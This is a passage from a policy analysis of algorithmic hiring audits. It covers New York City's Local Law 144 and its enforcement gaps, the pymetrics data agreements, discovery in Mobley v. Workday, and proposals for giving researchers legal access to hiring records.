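Firms that all follow the same ranking may also fill fewer jobs, because they compete for the same few people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies firms that can interview only a limited number of people. Suppose two firms can each interview one person, and the two best candidates have a 90% and an 80% chance of passing. If both firms interview the top candidate and reach the same verdict, they make 0.9 hires on average. If one of them interviews the second candidate instead, the average rises to 1.7.

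Firms that anticipate this can avoid most of the loss by interviewing people whom their competitors overlook. But Baek and colleagues show that a firm would struggle to learn from its own records which candidates are in demand, so the platform would have to tell it. This is a real exception to the fixed-jobs argument, and Hedden and Raghavan mention it as "a small caveat". The problem is probably less serious for pymetrics than in the model, because the vendor usually trains a separate algorithm for each client, so employers don't all see the same ranking. Firms could also keep interviewing people until they fill their jobs, though this would cost more.

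The loss in the quality of hires may be modest as well. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms act in their own interest, and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to welfare in such markets. Hedden and Raghavan cite a related result that the outcome firms reach on their own is at least half as good as the best possible one, and they say the loss is usually much smaller than half. These results cover only the total loss, not how it is distributed among applicants.

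The harm to an individual depends heavily on how long the rejections last. If a shared algorithm rejects the same people year after year, unemployment becomes concentrated on them even if the total is unchanged. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms could also keep rejecting the same people. Pymetrics fits the first point poorly in the short run, because it scores gameplay rather than qualifications and keeps the results for 330 days. Someone who completes a course during that time gets no credit for it from the games.

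Hedden and Raghavan suggest that perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm is that it learns too little. If every employer rejects the same kind of applicant, nobody finds out how those applicants would have performed, and the mistake can persist. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose between two options of unknown quality, always taking the one that had done better so far. They failed to identify the better option more often when everyone shared the same information than when separate groups learned on their own. With shared information, a few bad early results could lead everyone to abandon the better option, while separate groups were less likely to all abandon it. A shared algorithm could avoid this by deliberately selecting some candidates whose performance is uncertain, but each employer would take the risk of trying them while its competitors shared the benefit.

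## Mandatory bias audits in New York City

Outsiders could study pymetrics because the company agreed to share its data, but a vendor that expects bad results can decline. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law, the first of its kind, that requires employers who screen applicants with certain automated tools to commission a bias audit every year and publish the results. Its rules call for data on real applicants wherever there is enough of it, so the law is a good test of whether a legal duty to audit makes live outcomes public.

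### Who must commission an audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) makes employers and employment agencies, not vendors, responsible for bias audits. It applies to jobs based at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to one. An employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Auditors don't need a license or the city's approval.

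The law covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits "substantially assists or replaces" to cases where an employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose a bank and an insurer use the same pymetrics model. The bank gives the score more weight than any other criterion, while the insurer gives it the same weight as the résumé. Only the bank needs an audit, although the model may score both firms' applicants in exactly the same way.

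Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites with its date, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of these. Employers must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using such a tool.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without an audit is a separate violation. But the law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

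### When the data must come from real applicants

The rules distinguish historical data, which an employer collects while using the tool on real candidates, from test data, which is anything else. Historical data is the default. An employer may rely on test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, and the summary must then explain why and describe where the test data came from. The rules give three examples:

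| Employer's or agency's situation | Its own data alone | Data pooled with other employers | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Has none | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it for six months and has too little data | Not enough | Allowed if it contributes its six months | Allowed |
| Has used it for three years and has enough data | Allowed | Allowed if it contributes its three years | Not allowed |

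So a new tool can start with a static audit, but an employer with a long record has to use live outcomes. This design is sensible and goes further than anything pymetrics agreed to in 2020.

The exceptions are wide, though. The rules set no minimum for an employer's share of the pooled data. In guidance from June 2023, the City of New York adds that employers in a pool need not be hiring for the same type of position. The guidance sets no standard for statistical significance or test data. It also lets an employer limit the historical data to a certain region or period if the audit includes an explanation for the choice.

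The city also bans auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex. This avoids one source of error, but an employer that never asks about race has no usable historical data of its own. Under the city's guidance, it may use other employers' data or test data instead. An employer can therefore avoid publishing its own live results by not collecting the information.

### The city's example calculation

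The rules illustrate what an audit must contain with the example of a vendor that gives an auditor data from several employers using its résumé screener. In the example, the software selected 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. The ratio is above 0.8, but the gap is statistically significant (z is about 2.6). The rules don't require a significance test, so readers would have to calculate the significance themselves.

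The totals can hide a much worse result at one employer. The first row below comes from the city's example, and the other two are an invented split of the same applicants.

| Applicants | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employers in the pool | 412 of 797 (52%) | 170 of 390 (44%) | 0.84 |
| One employer | 110 of 200 (55%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.55 |
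| All the others | 302 of 597 (51%) | 140 of 290 (48%) | 0.95 |

The gap at the first employer has a z-value of about 4. That employer could still post the table for the whole pool because it contributed its data, and the table would not show its figure of 0.55.

The example also leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. To find out how much such gaps could matter, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated the extreme cases. If the software selected $k_g$ of $n_g$ known applicants from group $g$, and $x$ people of unknown race all belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie somewhere in the range

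$$\frac{k_g}{n_g + x} \;\le\; s_g \;\le\; \frac{k_g + x}{n_g + x}.$$

Under the extreme assumption that all 250 applicants of unknown race were Black, and with the white rate unchanged, the ratio in the city's example could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. If they instead had the same racial mix as the other applicants, about 38 would be Black, and the ratio would drop below 0.8 only if the software had selected fewer than seven of those 38. Missing data is therefore a minor problem in this example, but a much bigger one where most applicants' race is unknown, as in the pymetrics records.

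The software selected 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them a ratio of 0.79, the only one in the example below 0.8. An auditor could omit this ratio, though not the group's selection rate or number of applicants, because the rules make ratios optional for groups that form less than 2% of the data. Omitting it is reasonable because the gap could easily be due to chance, but a percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small for a useful ratio. In the rules' second example, which has only 168 applicants, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the data, so they get a ratio. It is 1.00, but it would have been 0.67 if one of the three who scored above the median had scored below it.

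That second example concerns a tool that scores people instead of selecting them. For these tools, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, whatever cutoff the employer uses. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants can therefore publish a ratio for the top half. In the earlier example of two groups with bell-shaped score distributions, the ratio was 0.70 for the top tenth and 0.85 for the top half.

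The rules define "selection rate" as either the share of applicants whom the tool puts in a certain class or the share who move forward in the hiring process. One audit may therefore cover the algorithm's recommendations, while another covers the employer's decisions after seeing them.

### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Among 391 employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

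The researchers drew their sample mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about low-wage jobs. They also included employers found in their pilot search for published audits, so the share with published audits is probably even lower among all employers in the city.

The low number looks like mass disobedience, but it doesn't prove that a single employer broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may:

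- not use such a tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and be withholding it;
- have sent its notices to applicants by email or post;
- have put the documents somewhere hard to find.

An outsider can't tell which of the missing audits are violations, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The 14 posted audits would mean full compliance if only 14 of the 267 employers used a tool covered by the law, but only 10% compliance if 140 did. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

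Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours over 18 months, and found 44 reports that 31 employers and vendors had posted by early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and position separately. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest. So the law has made public some live results that would probably have stayed private.

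The researchers often could not tell how much of the data behind those results came from the employer that posted the audit, and 62% of the audits did not identify the job. Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to repeat results from the same analyses. The rules allow employers to share an audit, but an applicant who reads a shared audit may learn almost nothing about the employer that posted it.

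At least one audit used test data with scores from a random number generator. In a large sample, random scores will produce ratios close to 1 however the real tool behaves, so this data was useless for auditing the tool.

The results of the two studies are closer than they look. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. A complete audit contains 23 ratios, so if 2.3% of all ratios were below 0.8 and they were spread at random, about 40% of complete audits would contain at least one. Many of the 23 groups are small, so some low ratios are probably due to chance, and the 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate.

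Missing data adds further uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants. For the audits that reported how many, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible values for each ratio and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% were below 0.8.

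Published audits are also unlikely to be typical. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. An employer's lawyers might well prefer paying a fine to publishing a ratio that a plaintiff could use. Wright and colleagues estimate that fines for a year of daily violations would total at most $547,500, but a discrimination suit can cost far more.

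### What auditors could not get

An auditor hired by the employer needs data that the vendor often holds, but the law does not require the vendor to hand it over. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. One called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and described having to press it aggressively for data. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had kept them from getting data they needed. Groves (2024) writes in *Code & conduct*, a policy report on the same interviews, that auditors routinely name access to data as their greatest obstacle.

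Employers held data back too. One auditor said some clients were "frugal" with it at first and gave full access only after early results suggested a problem. Other clients had not collected data on race or gender because the subject was sensitive, and then wrongly argued that their tools could not be biased.

Some clients filled gaps in their demographic data in ways the rules forbid. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that people still inferred race and gender from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split between men and women because the US population is split that way. An impact ratio based on that assumption would not measure how the tool treats women.

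Auditors also worried about the freedom to choose data. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily "pick rows that would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also leave open how auditors get access to the algorithm and what evidence they should collect. Two auditors of the same tool could therefore both follow the rules and publish different ratios.

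The interviewees are a small group of people who sell audits or related services and may want stricter rules, so their accounts can't establish how common each practice is. But the interviews are the only evidence here on audits that employers never posted. Several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool within the law's scope and then declined to publish it. Some interviewees thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. If they are right, the published ratios are much better than those of a typical tool.

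### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the main findings.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors later reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases. Because both reviews covered the same companies, the choice of companies can't explain the difference. However, the 17 cases are not proven violations, and one company may account for more than one of them.

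According to DLA Piper, the state auditors blamed poor procedure. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The state auditors also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line, about automated hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department, although the department relied on complaints to find violations. Complaints that do reach the department may still not lead to action, because the city asks for the name and type of the tool. An applicant is unlikely to know these if the employer broke the law by not telling her about the tool.

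In its reply, the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits itself, advises employers in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* to prepare for stronger enforcement. The city council also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The study may lead to better rules, but it does not change what an audit must contain. In a late August briefing, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings as evidence of significant gaps in enforcement.

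### What better enforcement could fix

If the department kept all its promises and caught every violation, more employers would post audits, including those now withholding bad ones. The law requires employers to publish the date of first use, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it in 86% of audits. They also found new reports in 2024 for only 13 of the 25 from 2023. Inspectors could find and correct missing dates by reading the websites, and could ask employers without a new report whether they still use the tool. They could also stop auditors from inventing demographic data and from using test data where enough historical data exists.

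Enforcement would help less in settling which employers the law covers. By interviewing employers and watching them use a tool, inspectors could catch an employer that depends on a score while claiming otherwise, but they could do nothing about the insurer that really gives the score and the résumé equal weight. Some employers may also respond to enforcement by giving up the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had already done so without any enforcement. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The algorithm would then not be used on applicants in the city, but the public would learn nothing about how it treats applicants elsewhere.

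The remaining gaps come from the rules themselves. A fully compliant audit can still pool applicants from different employers, such as a bank and a warehouse, compare how often each group scores above the median instead of the employer's cutoff, and leave out everyone who did not state their race. It need not cover age or disability. It also can't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly, because it publishes only totals for each group.

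In BABL AI's New York audit of pymetrics, the pooled ratios were well above 0.8. They were also well above 0.8 in the pymetrics records where Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 positions. Perfect enforcement of the current rules would not have revealed those positions.

The city could probably close several of these gaps without a new law. The 2021 law requires an audit to test for disparate impact by race and sex but does not specify a method. Pooling, the median and the 2% exclusion come from the department's rules. The department could require every employer with enough applicants to publish separate results for each position at the cutoff it actually uses, and keep pooled data for positions too small to test alone.

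## How outsiders get access to live data

Even a stricter version of New York City's audit law would make only totals public. Testing each position separately, or following one applicant across employers, requires a record of every application, and vendors and employers hold those records. An outsider can get them by agreement, through a court or a regulator, under a law that opens them to researchers, or from the applicants themselves.

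| Route | What outsiders can see | Who controls access | Can access end early? | Can others check the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 audit contract | Code, manuals and test data | Vendor | The vendor ran the computer that held the data | Only from the published reports |
| Data use agreement behind the 2026 study | Live scores and recommendations at 156 employers | Vendor | Yes, on 30 days' notice | Not without the vendor's consent |
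| Lawsuit | What the court orders the parties or third parties to produce | Judge | Yes, through dismissal or settlement | Rarely |
| Regulator's investigation | Potentially everything, but only for officials | Agency | Yes, if its priorities change | Rarely |
| Researcher-access law | What the regulator approves | Regulator | Not by the vendor alone | Yes, if a second team applies |
| Applicants' own requests | One person's record at a time | Company and applicant | Yes, an applicant can withdraw | Only if donors agree to share |

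### Two contracts with pymetrics

Northeastern University and pymetrics signed the contract for the 2020 audit that March. Pymetrics paid the full sum as a grant to the university, rather than directly to the auditors, before they delivered their findings, so it couldn't withhold the money over a bad result. Wilson and colleagues decided against working for free because it would set a standard that only well-funded auditors could meet, and because graduate students would have worked unpaid. The arrangement protected the payment for this audit, but an auditor who hopes for another commission still has a reason to please the company.

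Pymetrics could review what the auditors wrote, but the auditors had the final say. They agreed to give the company 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it publicly, a practice they took from cybersecurity. To keep the code and data from leaking, they did all their analysis inside a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud that pymetrics set up and paid for. The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, also promised not to take a job with a competitor. Northeastern University's web page *Algorithm Audits* has the contract, the budget and the final report, with one section on model training redacted. Pymetrics paid for the audit, and the terms of vendor-funded audits are rarely public.

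Bommasani and colleagues also published their data use agreement. It includes no payment to the university, which instead had to report its results to the company. The researchers received copies of the data through secure transfers, so they did not have to work on the vendor's machine. The main terms were:

- The researchers had to send the company any paper at least 30 days before publication. The company could remove only its confidential information, and could ask for up to 30 more days to file patent applications.
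- If a paper contained negative findings, the company could start fixing the problems at once and have its efforts described in the paper.
- The researchers could use the data only for the agreed project and could not pass it on without consent.
- Either side could end the agreement on 30 days' notice.
- The university had to delete the data within 24 hours of the end of the term, and to cover the company's losses from any claims over its handling of the data.

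These terms protected the researchers' conclusions well. The section on publication stays in force after termination, so pymetrics could not have suppressed a critical draft by ending the agreement. But it could have taken away the data, leaving the researchers unable to run any further analysis a peer reviewer asked for.

The terms gave the researchers less independence in what they could examine. Pymetrics supplied the dataset, and its staff discussed the data cleaning with them. The company also ran the simulation in which 495 models scored 939 applicants, so the researchers had to trust that it used the right models. None of this suggests that pymetrics interfered, and the results were unflattering to the company.

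### Replication and the next vendor

The researchers' access to the data was due to end on December 31, 2025, almost six months before they presented their paper at a conference in June 2026. Unless the parties extended the term, the researchers could no longer run new calculations by then, so they could not respond to a critic who wanted results for US employers alone. If they shared their code, others could check the method but not the numbers.

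Another team would need its own contract to see the data. Pymetrics kept the right to share the data with others, but nothing obliges Harver, which now owns Pymetrics, to do so. A future agreement could solve this by leaving a frozen copy of the data with an independent archive for several years, so that a second team could rerun the analysis there without taking any data away. The US Census Bureau similarly lets approved researchers work with confidential records in secure data centers.

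Finding a second vendor may be harder. Pymetrics had a commercial reason to accept the 2020 audit, since it planned to give the report to its clients, but in 2026 it got headlines about racial disparities. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their work may discourage vendors from sharing data and from collecting demographic information at all. Vendors that expect good results are also more likely to agree to a study, so even a dozen voluntary studies could make the industry look better than it is.

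Employers could counter this by treating a refusal as a warning sign and buying from vendors that allow outside research. But an employer that learns of adverse impact in its own hiring may become easier to sue. Many may therefore prefer a vendor that doesn't check for it, so voluntary access will probably stay rare.

### What Mobley v. Workday has produced

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would not share voluntarily. The most important test so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants accuse the software company of discrimination. There has been little litigation over AI hiring tools, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The amount of potential evidence is large. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, according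 to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday's AI features did not score all of those applications, but the total is about 85 times the number in the four years of pymetrics records.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claim go ahead. In May 2025 she preliminarily certified a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the standard for this step is low. Preliminary certification makes class-wide discovery possible, in which each side can demand evidence from the other and subpoena third parties.

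The plaintiffs' lawyers were slow to use this power. Workday gave them a customer list on October 7, 2025, but by mid-January they had not subpoenaed any third parties. Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". Outsiders with the right to demand data also need the staff and money to pursue it.

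On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on the main requests, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

| Evidence the plaintiffs wanted | Ruling | What it might have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data | Denied | Whether Workday knew of disparities |
| Customers' applicant data, from Workday | Denied | Live selection rates by group |
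| Workday's EEO-1 reports and federal contractor documents | Granted | Disparities at Workday itself, which uses its own tools |

Beeler found that Workday did not control the applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain the data from customers on demand. She did not rule that the data was irrelevant. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) traces the lack of control to Workday's standard contract, under which each customer owns its data. But some of the employers the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work together on a solution. Until they find one, applicants can have a good claim to the data and still be unable to get it from either Workday or the employers.

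Beeler denied the request for the bias tests because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh, the privilege covers the data, the code and the results. Workday had said in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore advertise its testing and keep the results secret. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction. However, a company that relied on the results in its defense would probably have to disclose them.

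The plaintiffs obtained some data, but Bot Mutiny reports Workday's argument that it contained no ages, so their expert did not analyze age. Workday also argued that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The people who have joined the age claim could supply their own ages, but they are all 40 or over, and calculating an impact ratio would also require the results of younger applicants.

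Lin will hold a hearing on March 9, 2027, on whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether the age collective can stay together. Workday argues that each employer configures the features and makes its own decisions, so a court could judge Workday's role only job by job. Testing each position separately is the best way to measure adverse impact, but the more the results differ between positions, the harder it is for the plaintiffs to argue that all applicants share one claim. In 2025, Lin took the view that common evidence could settle whether Workday's system has a disparate impact, whatever weight each employer gives its recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. She decided this before the parties had gathered most of their evidence, and will now apply a stricter standard.

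The hearing is about whether to certify the classes, not whether the software discriminates. If Lin certifies them, the plaintiffs will have much more money at stake and a stronger case for demanding records from employers. If she refuses, applicants can still sue individually, but few could pay for the statistical work. A protective order already keeps some material in the case confidential, and a settlement could leave most of the records sealed, so researchers might get no data even if the plaintiffs win.

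### The credit-reporting case against Eightfold

In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court. They argue that the company is a consumer reporting agency, like a firm that runs background checks, because it gathers information about applicants and gives employers a score for each one. This claim doesn't require evidence of a racial disparity.

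Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, an employer that wants a consumer report on an applicant must first tell her and get her written permission. Before it rejects her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can also dispute errors with the agency that compiled the report.

The dispute is about what Eightfold does with the data. The law covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold draws on outside sources to build profiles of applicants. Eightfold says that it uses only what candidates share or its customers provide, and that it does not scrape social media. If that is right, it can argue that it merely supplies software that employers use to process their own applications.

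If the plaintiffs win, applicants would learn about reports that they now never see. But each applicant would get only her own report, without anyone else's race or results. The law also lets an agency withhold "risk scores or predictors" when someone asks for her file, so an applicant might see her score only if it is part of the report that the employer must show her before rejecting her.

### Regulators

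The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, can demand records without filing a lawsuit first. It investigates complaints, and any of its commissioners can open a case even if no one has complained. If a company ignores a subpoena from the agency, the agency can ask a court to enforce it.

The EEOC has used this power against a vendor. After a woman with hearing and speech impairments scored poorly on a personality test and failed to get a job at the supermarket chain Kroger, the agency subpoenaed the test's supplier, Kronos. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the request could extend beyond the woman's state and the jobs she had applied for. But the court refused to let the agency ask about race, because her complaint concerned disability. The EEOC can therefore seek a vendor's records across many locations, but the original complaint limits what it can ask about.

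Outsiders usually learn little from an EEOC investigation. Until a lawsuit begins, Title VII makes it a crime for EEOC staff to publish what they collect, so researchers can't check the agency's analysis of cases it settles or drops without suing.

Political change can also end this route. In 2024 the EEOC supported Mobley, arguing that a vendor could be directly liable for discrimination caused by its AI, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules and the EEOC to review its pending cases. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the agency planned to close its remaining disparate impact complaints by the end of that month.

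Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and the order does not repeal that law. But the federal agency with the best powers to investigate vendors has largely stopped pursuing such cases. This matters a great deal for algorithms, because when a model that never receives an applicant's race harms a racial group, it usually does so through disparate impact rather than open discrimination.

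In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited providers of AI recruitment tools in 2023 and 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed gender or ethnicity from names. Some providers collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the providers accepted nearly all of them in full. However, the providers took part voluntarily, and the regulator did not name them when it described the problems. It examined how they handled data and did not publish impact ratios for real jobs.

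### Laws on logs and records

Regulators and plaintiffs can obtain only data that someone has kept. The EU's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk, so they must automatically record events while they run. Both the vendor and the employer must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and the vendor must also monitor how the system performs after release. Authorities can demand documents and datasets, and in some cases source code.

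Bommasani and colleagues expected these duties to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has since postponed them for hiring systems to December 2, 2027. Even then, the Act will not give researchers a right to the logs. It also doesn't specify that the logs must include an applicant's ethnicity or whether she got the job. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's gameplay for 330 days, so her earliest log could be deleted while she is still applying with the same results.

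US federal rules generally require private employers to keep hiring records for one year, or until the end of the case if someone files a complaint. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which would be long enough to study repeated rejection over several job searches. CDF Labor Law warns employers that an agency or plaintiff may infer adverse impact if they fail to keep data on it. This is a sensible rule, because otherwise an employer could protect itself by collecting nothing.

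Illinois requires employers to keep and report data on race and ethnicity if they rely only on an AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to meet in person. They must send the state yearly figures for the applicants they invite, those they don't, and those they hire. The state then analyzes the figures for signs of racial bias. An employer can avoid the requirement by having a recruiter take part in deciding whom to invite.

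### A researcher-access law for hiring

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators consider giving researchers a legal right to hiring data. Their model is the EU's Digital Services Act, whose Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For data that is not public, it works as follows:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge.
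2. If the regulator approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it lacks the data or because access would endanger security or trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative.
4. The regulator decides, and the platform must provide the data.

The platform can object but has no veto, and it can't end the project on 30 days' notice. A second team can request the same data, which makes replication possible. The procedure has been available only since October 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. But the European Commission has shown it will enforce researcher access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted X's public data.

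Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act may already help outsiders study one part of hiring. LinkedIn is large enough to be covered, and researchers can request its data to study risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. But a screening vendor like pymetrics is not an online platform as the Act defines the term, so researchers cannot use Article 40 to get its records.

A version of the law for hiring would need a lower threshold than 45 million users. Pymetrics assessed only 3.4 million people in four years, yet that was enough to affect hiring at 156 employers. A threshold based on yearly applications or on the number of client employers would fit better. The law would also have to bind both employers and vendors, or researchers would face the same problem as Mobley's lawyers, with each holder referring them to the other for the data. And it would need rules on collecting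 data on race and keeping records, because researchers can't study data that was never collected or kept.

Another precedent is the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, under which most lenders report each application with the applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision. The government publishes most of this data with the applicants' identities removed, so anyone can compare approval rates between groups at a particular bank and check other people's calculations. A similar register for hiring would be more useful than New York's summaries for measuring adverse impact by position. It would need a protected identifier for each applicant to show whether the same person was rejected repeatedly. Positions with few applicants would pose a privacy risk, because colleagues might recognize the only Black applicant for a job.

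### Applicants' requests and data donation

Applicants can ask for their own data without anyone's approval. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must normally answer within a month. If it used an automated decision with significant effects, it must also explain the logic involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that produces a score can count as making such a decision if others rely heavily on the score. A hiring vendor may therefore have to explain the logic behind its scores to applicants directly. Job applicants in California have had a right to their personal information since 2023.

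Researchers could ask many applicants to request their records and donate them. The donated records would cover applications made through several vendors, which no single vendor's records do, and each person could link her own applications. The German campaign OpenSCHUFA tried this with credit scores in 2018. A few thousand people donated their files, which was enough for journalists to find odd results and errors, but the donors were not representative of the population.

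The same approach would produce little data on individual jobs. Suppose 2% of the 2,404 applicants for an average pymetrics position donated their records. If their racial mix matched that of the whole dataset, only about two Black and seven white applicants would have stated their race. No statistical test could find a disparity in such a small group. Even a large campaign would work only for the biggest employers, or for questions that don't depend on comparing applicants for the same job.

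Donors also differ from other applicants, since people who suspect unfair treatment have more reason to take part. Suppose an algorithm recommends 54% of applicants in group A and 42% in group B, a ratio of 0.78. If 1% of recommended applicants and 3% of rejected applicants in each group donate their data, the rates among donors are 28% and 19%, and the ratio falls to 0.69. Researchers could avoid this error by comparing the groups' odds of being recommended, because the ratio of those odds is the same among donors as among all applicants. This method fails if rejected people from one group are more likely to donate than rejected people from the other.

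### The vendors' objections

Vendors have reasonable grounds to resist some of these routes. Wilson and colleagues accept that a company must avoid revealing so much that a competitor could copy its product. This objection is strong for source code and for complete records of applicants' features and scores, which a competitor could use to train a close imitation of the model. It is much weaker for live outcomes, because researchers need only each applicant's group and recommendation to calculate an impact ratio for a position. A law could make this smaller dataset available by default and require a secure setting for the features, which researchers need to find out why a disparity occurs.

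European law already takes a similar approach to individual requests. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain to a person how it used her data in an automated decision, but need not hand over the algorithm. If the company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

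Privacy is a more serious objection to sharing live records. Applicants played the games to get a job, not to take part in research, and a record of their rejections could harm them if it leaked. Removing names helps, but an employer, job title and application date may be enough to identify someone. Pymetrics' data use agreement with the researchers required encryption and a log of everyone with access, and it banned re-identifying people. It also required the data to be deleted, which protects applicants but prevents replication. Keeping the data in a secure archive would be a better compromise, though some risk of a leak would remain for longer.

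Vendors and employers also fear liability. A published ratio below 0.8 could prompt lawsuits against the employer, and a company whose tests find a problem creates evidence that it knew. If only companies that test are penalized, fewer will test. That is a good reason to protect voluntary tests, but not to withhold the results of real applicants, who may have a legal claim.

US lending law lets a lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs, if it corrects any likely violation it finds. The protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, and not the lender's existing loan files. A similar rule for hiring could protect a vendor that runs a static audit on new test data and fixes the problems it finds, while still letting courts and regulators obtain the records of real applicants.
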